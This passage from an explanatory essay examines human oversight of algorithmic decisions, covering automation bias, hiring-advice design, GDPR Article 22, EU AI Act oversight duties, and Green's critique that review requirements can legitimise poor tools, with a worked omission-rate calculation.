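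Employers would also find this advice hard to design. McLaughlin and Spiess derive a rule that uses records of people's unaided decisions to choose the advice. Suppose recruiters without software reject 40 of 100 applicants of some type, and 30 of those 40 would have done well in the job. If an employer loses as much from a bad hire as it gains from a good one, the software should recommend hiring that type. If only 10 of the 40 would have done well, and most of the 60 hired did well, the software should make no recommendation. The calculation requires knowing how rejected applicants would have performed, which employers seldom know.

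### What European law requires

Two European laws rely on human review. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, the law authorises or the person has explicitly consented to. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

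The GDPR restricts certain decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so the quality of human review matters. European data protection authorities have said that the review must be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Ranked shortlists raise a similar question, because if a recruiter reads only ten of 200 applications in full, the software alone may have rejected the other 190.

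Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, including recruitment software, and mentions automation bias by name. Suppliers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much, and disregard or reverse their output. Under Article 26, organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

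As passed in 2024, the Act applied these duties to recruitment software and most other high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Employers should check the current text of the Act, because the date in the 2024 version may have changed.

The evidence on training suggests that awareness is a weak safeguard against missing information. The students whom Skitka taught about automation bias followed fewer wrong instructions but missed just as many events that the system did not announce. Article 14 of the EU AI Act has a stronger rule for software that identifies people from biometric data such as their faces. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Separate checks matter because pairs of students gained little from watching together.

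*From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on AI in legal work, argues that reviewing an AI's output cannot fulfil a duty to catch omissions, even in principle. A lawyer can look up each case that an AI-written brief cites, but must redo the research to find a binding precedent the AI missed.

This is slightly too strong, since an experienced lawyer may notice that a leading case is missing. But the argument shows why a law that requires only review of the output gives little protection when the reviewer doesn't know about the missing material. The paper also argues that statistical methods don't apply to AI-written documents because each one is unique. Although these methods can't show whether a particular brief lacks a precedent, they can estimate how often a tool leaves one out, as the evaluations of medical summaries did. A lawyer needs that estimate to decide how much research to repeat.

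### Whether a duty to review protects poor tools

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and concluded that most people cannot provide the oversight these policies expect. Green's larger objection is that the policies make faulty tools seem acceptable. An agency can answer criticism of a tool by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, and then blame that person when something goes wrong.

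A simple calculation shows when this would do more harm than good. Let m be the share of cases in which a tool leaves out a decisive fact, and c the share of those omissions that reviewers catch. The share that gets through is

m × (1 − c).

If a tool leaves out a decisive fact in 5% of cases and reviewers catch 40% of these omissions, 3% of cases still have an undetected omission. But if the agency buys a cheaper tool because it expects reviewers to catch omissions, and that tool leaves out a decisive fact in 10% of cases, 6% go undetected. This is worse than using the better tool with no review. At this catch rate, a duty to review increases undetected omissions if it leads the agency to accept a tool with more than about 1.7 times as many omissions.

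There is little evidence on how often agencies make that trade, so Green's objection is plausible but hard to quantify. One reason to keep the duty to review is that some reviewers do catch serious errors, as the Allegheny County hotline workers did when risk scores were wrongly low. The duty is worth more when reviewers, like those workers, have information of their own and time to use it. It also lets a person harmed by a decision appeal to someone who has the power to change it.

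Green proposes requiring an agency to justify using the tool at all and to show evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public could then review the plan before the agency adopted it. Green does not propose handing the decisions to software, and the proposal is compatible with keeping the duty to review. Before relying on either the tool or its reviewers, the agency could plant omissions in a trial to measure c and compare summaries with full records to measure m.
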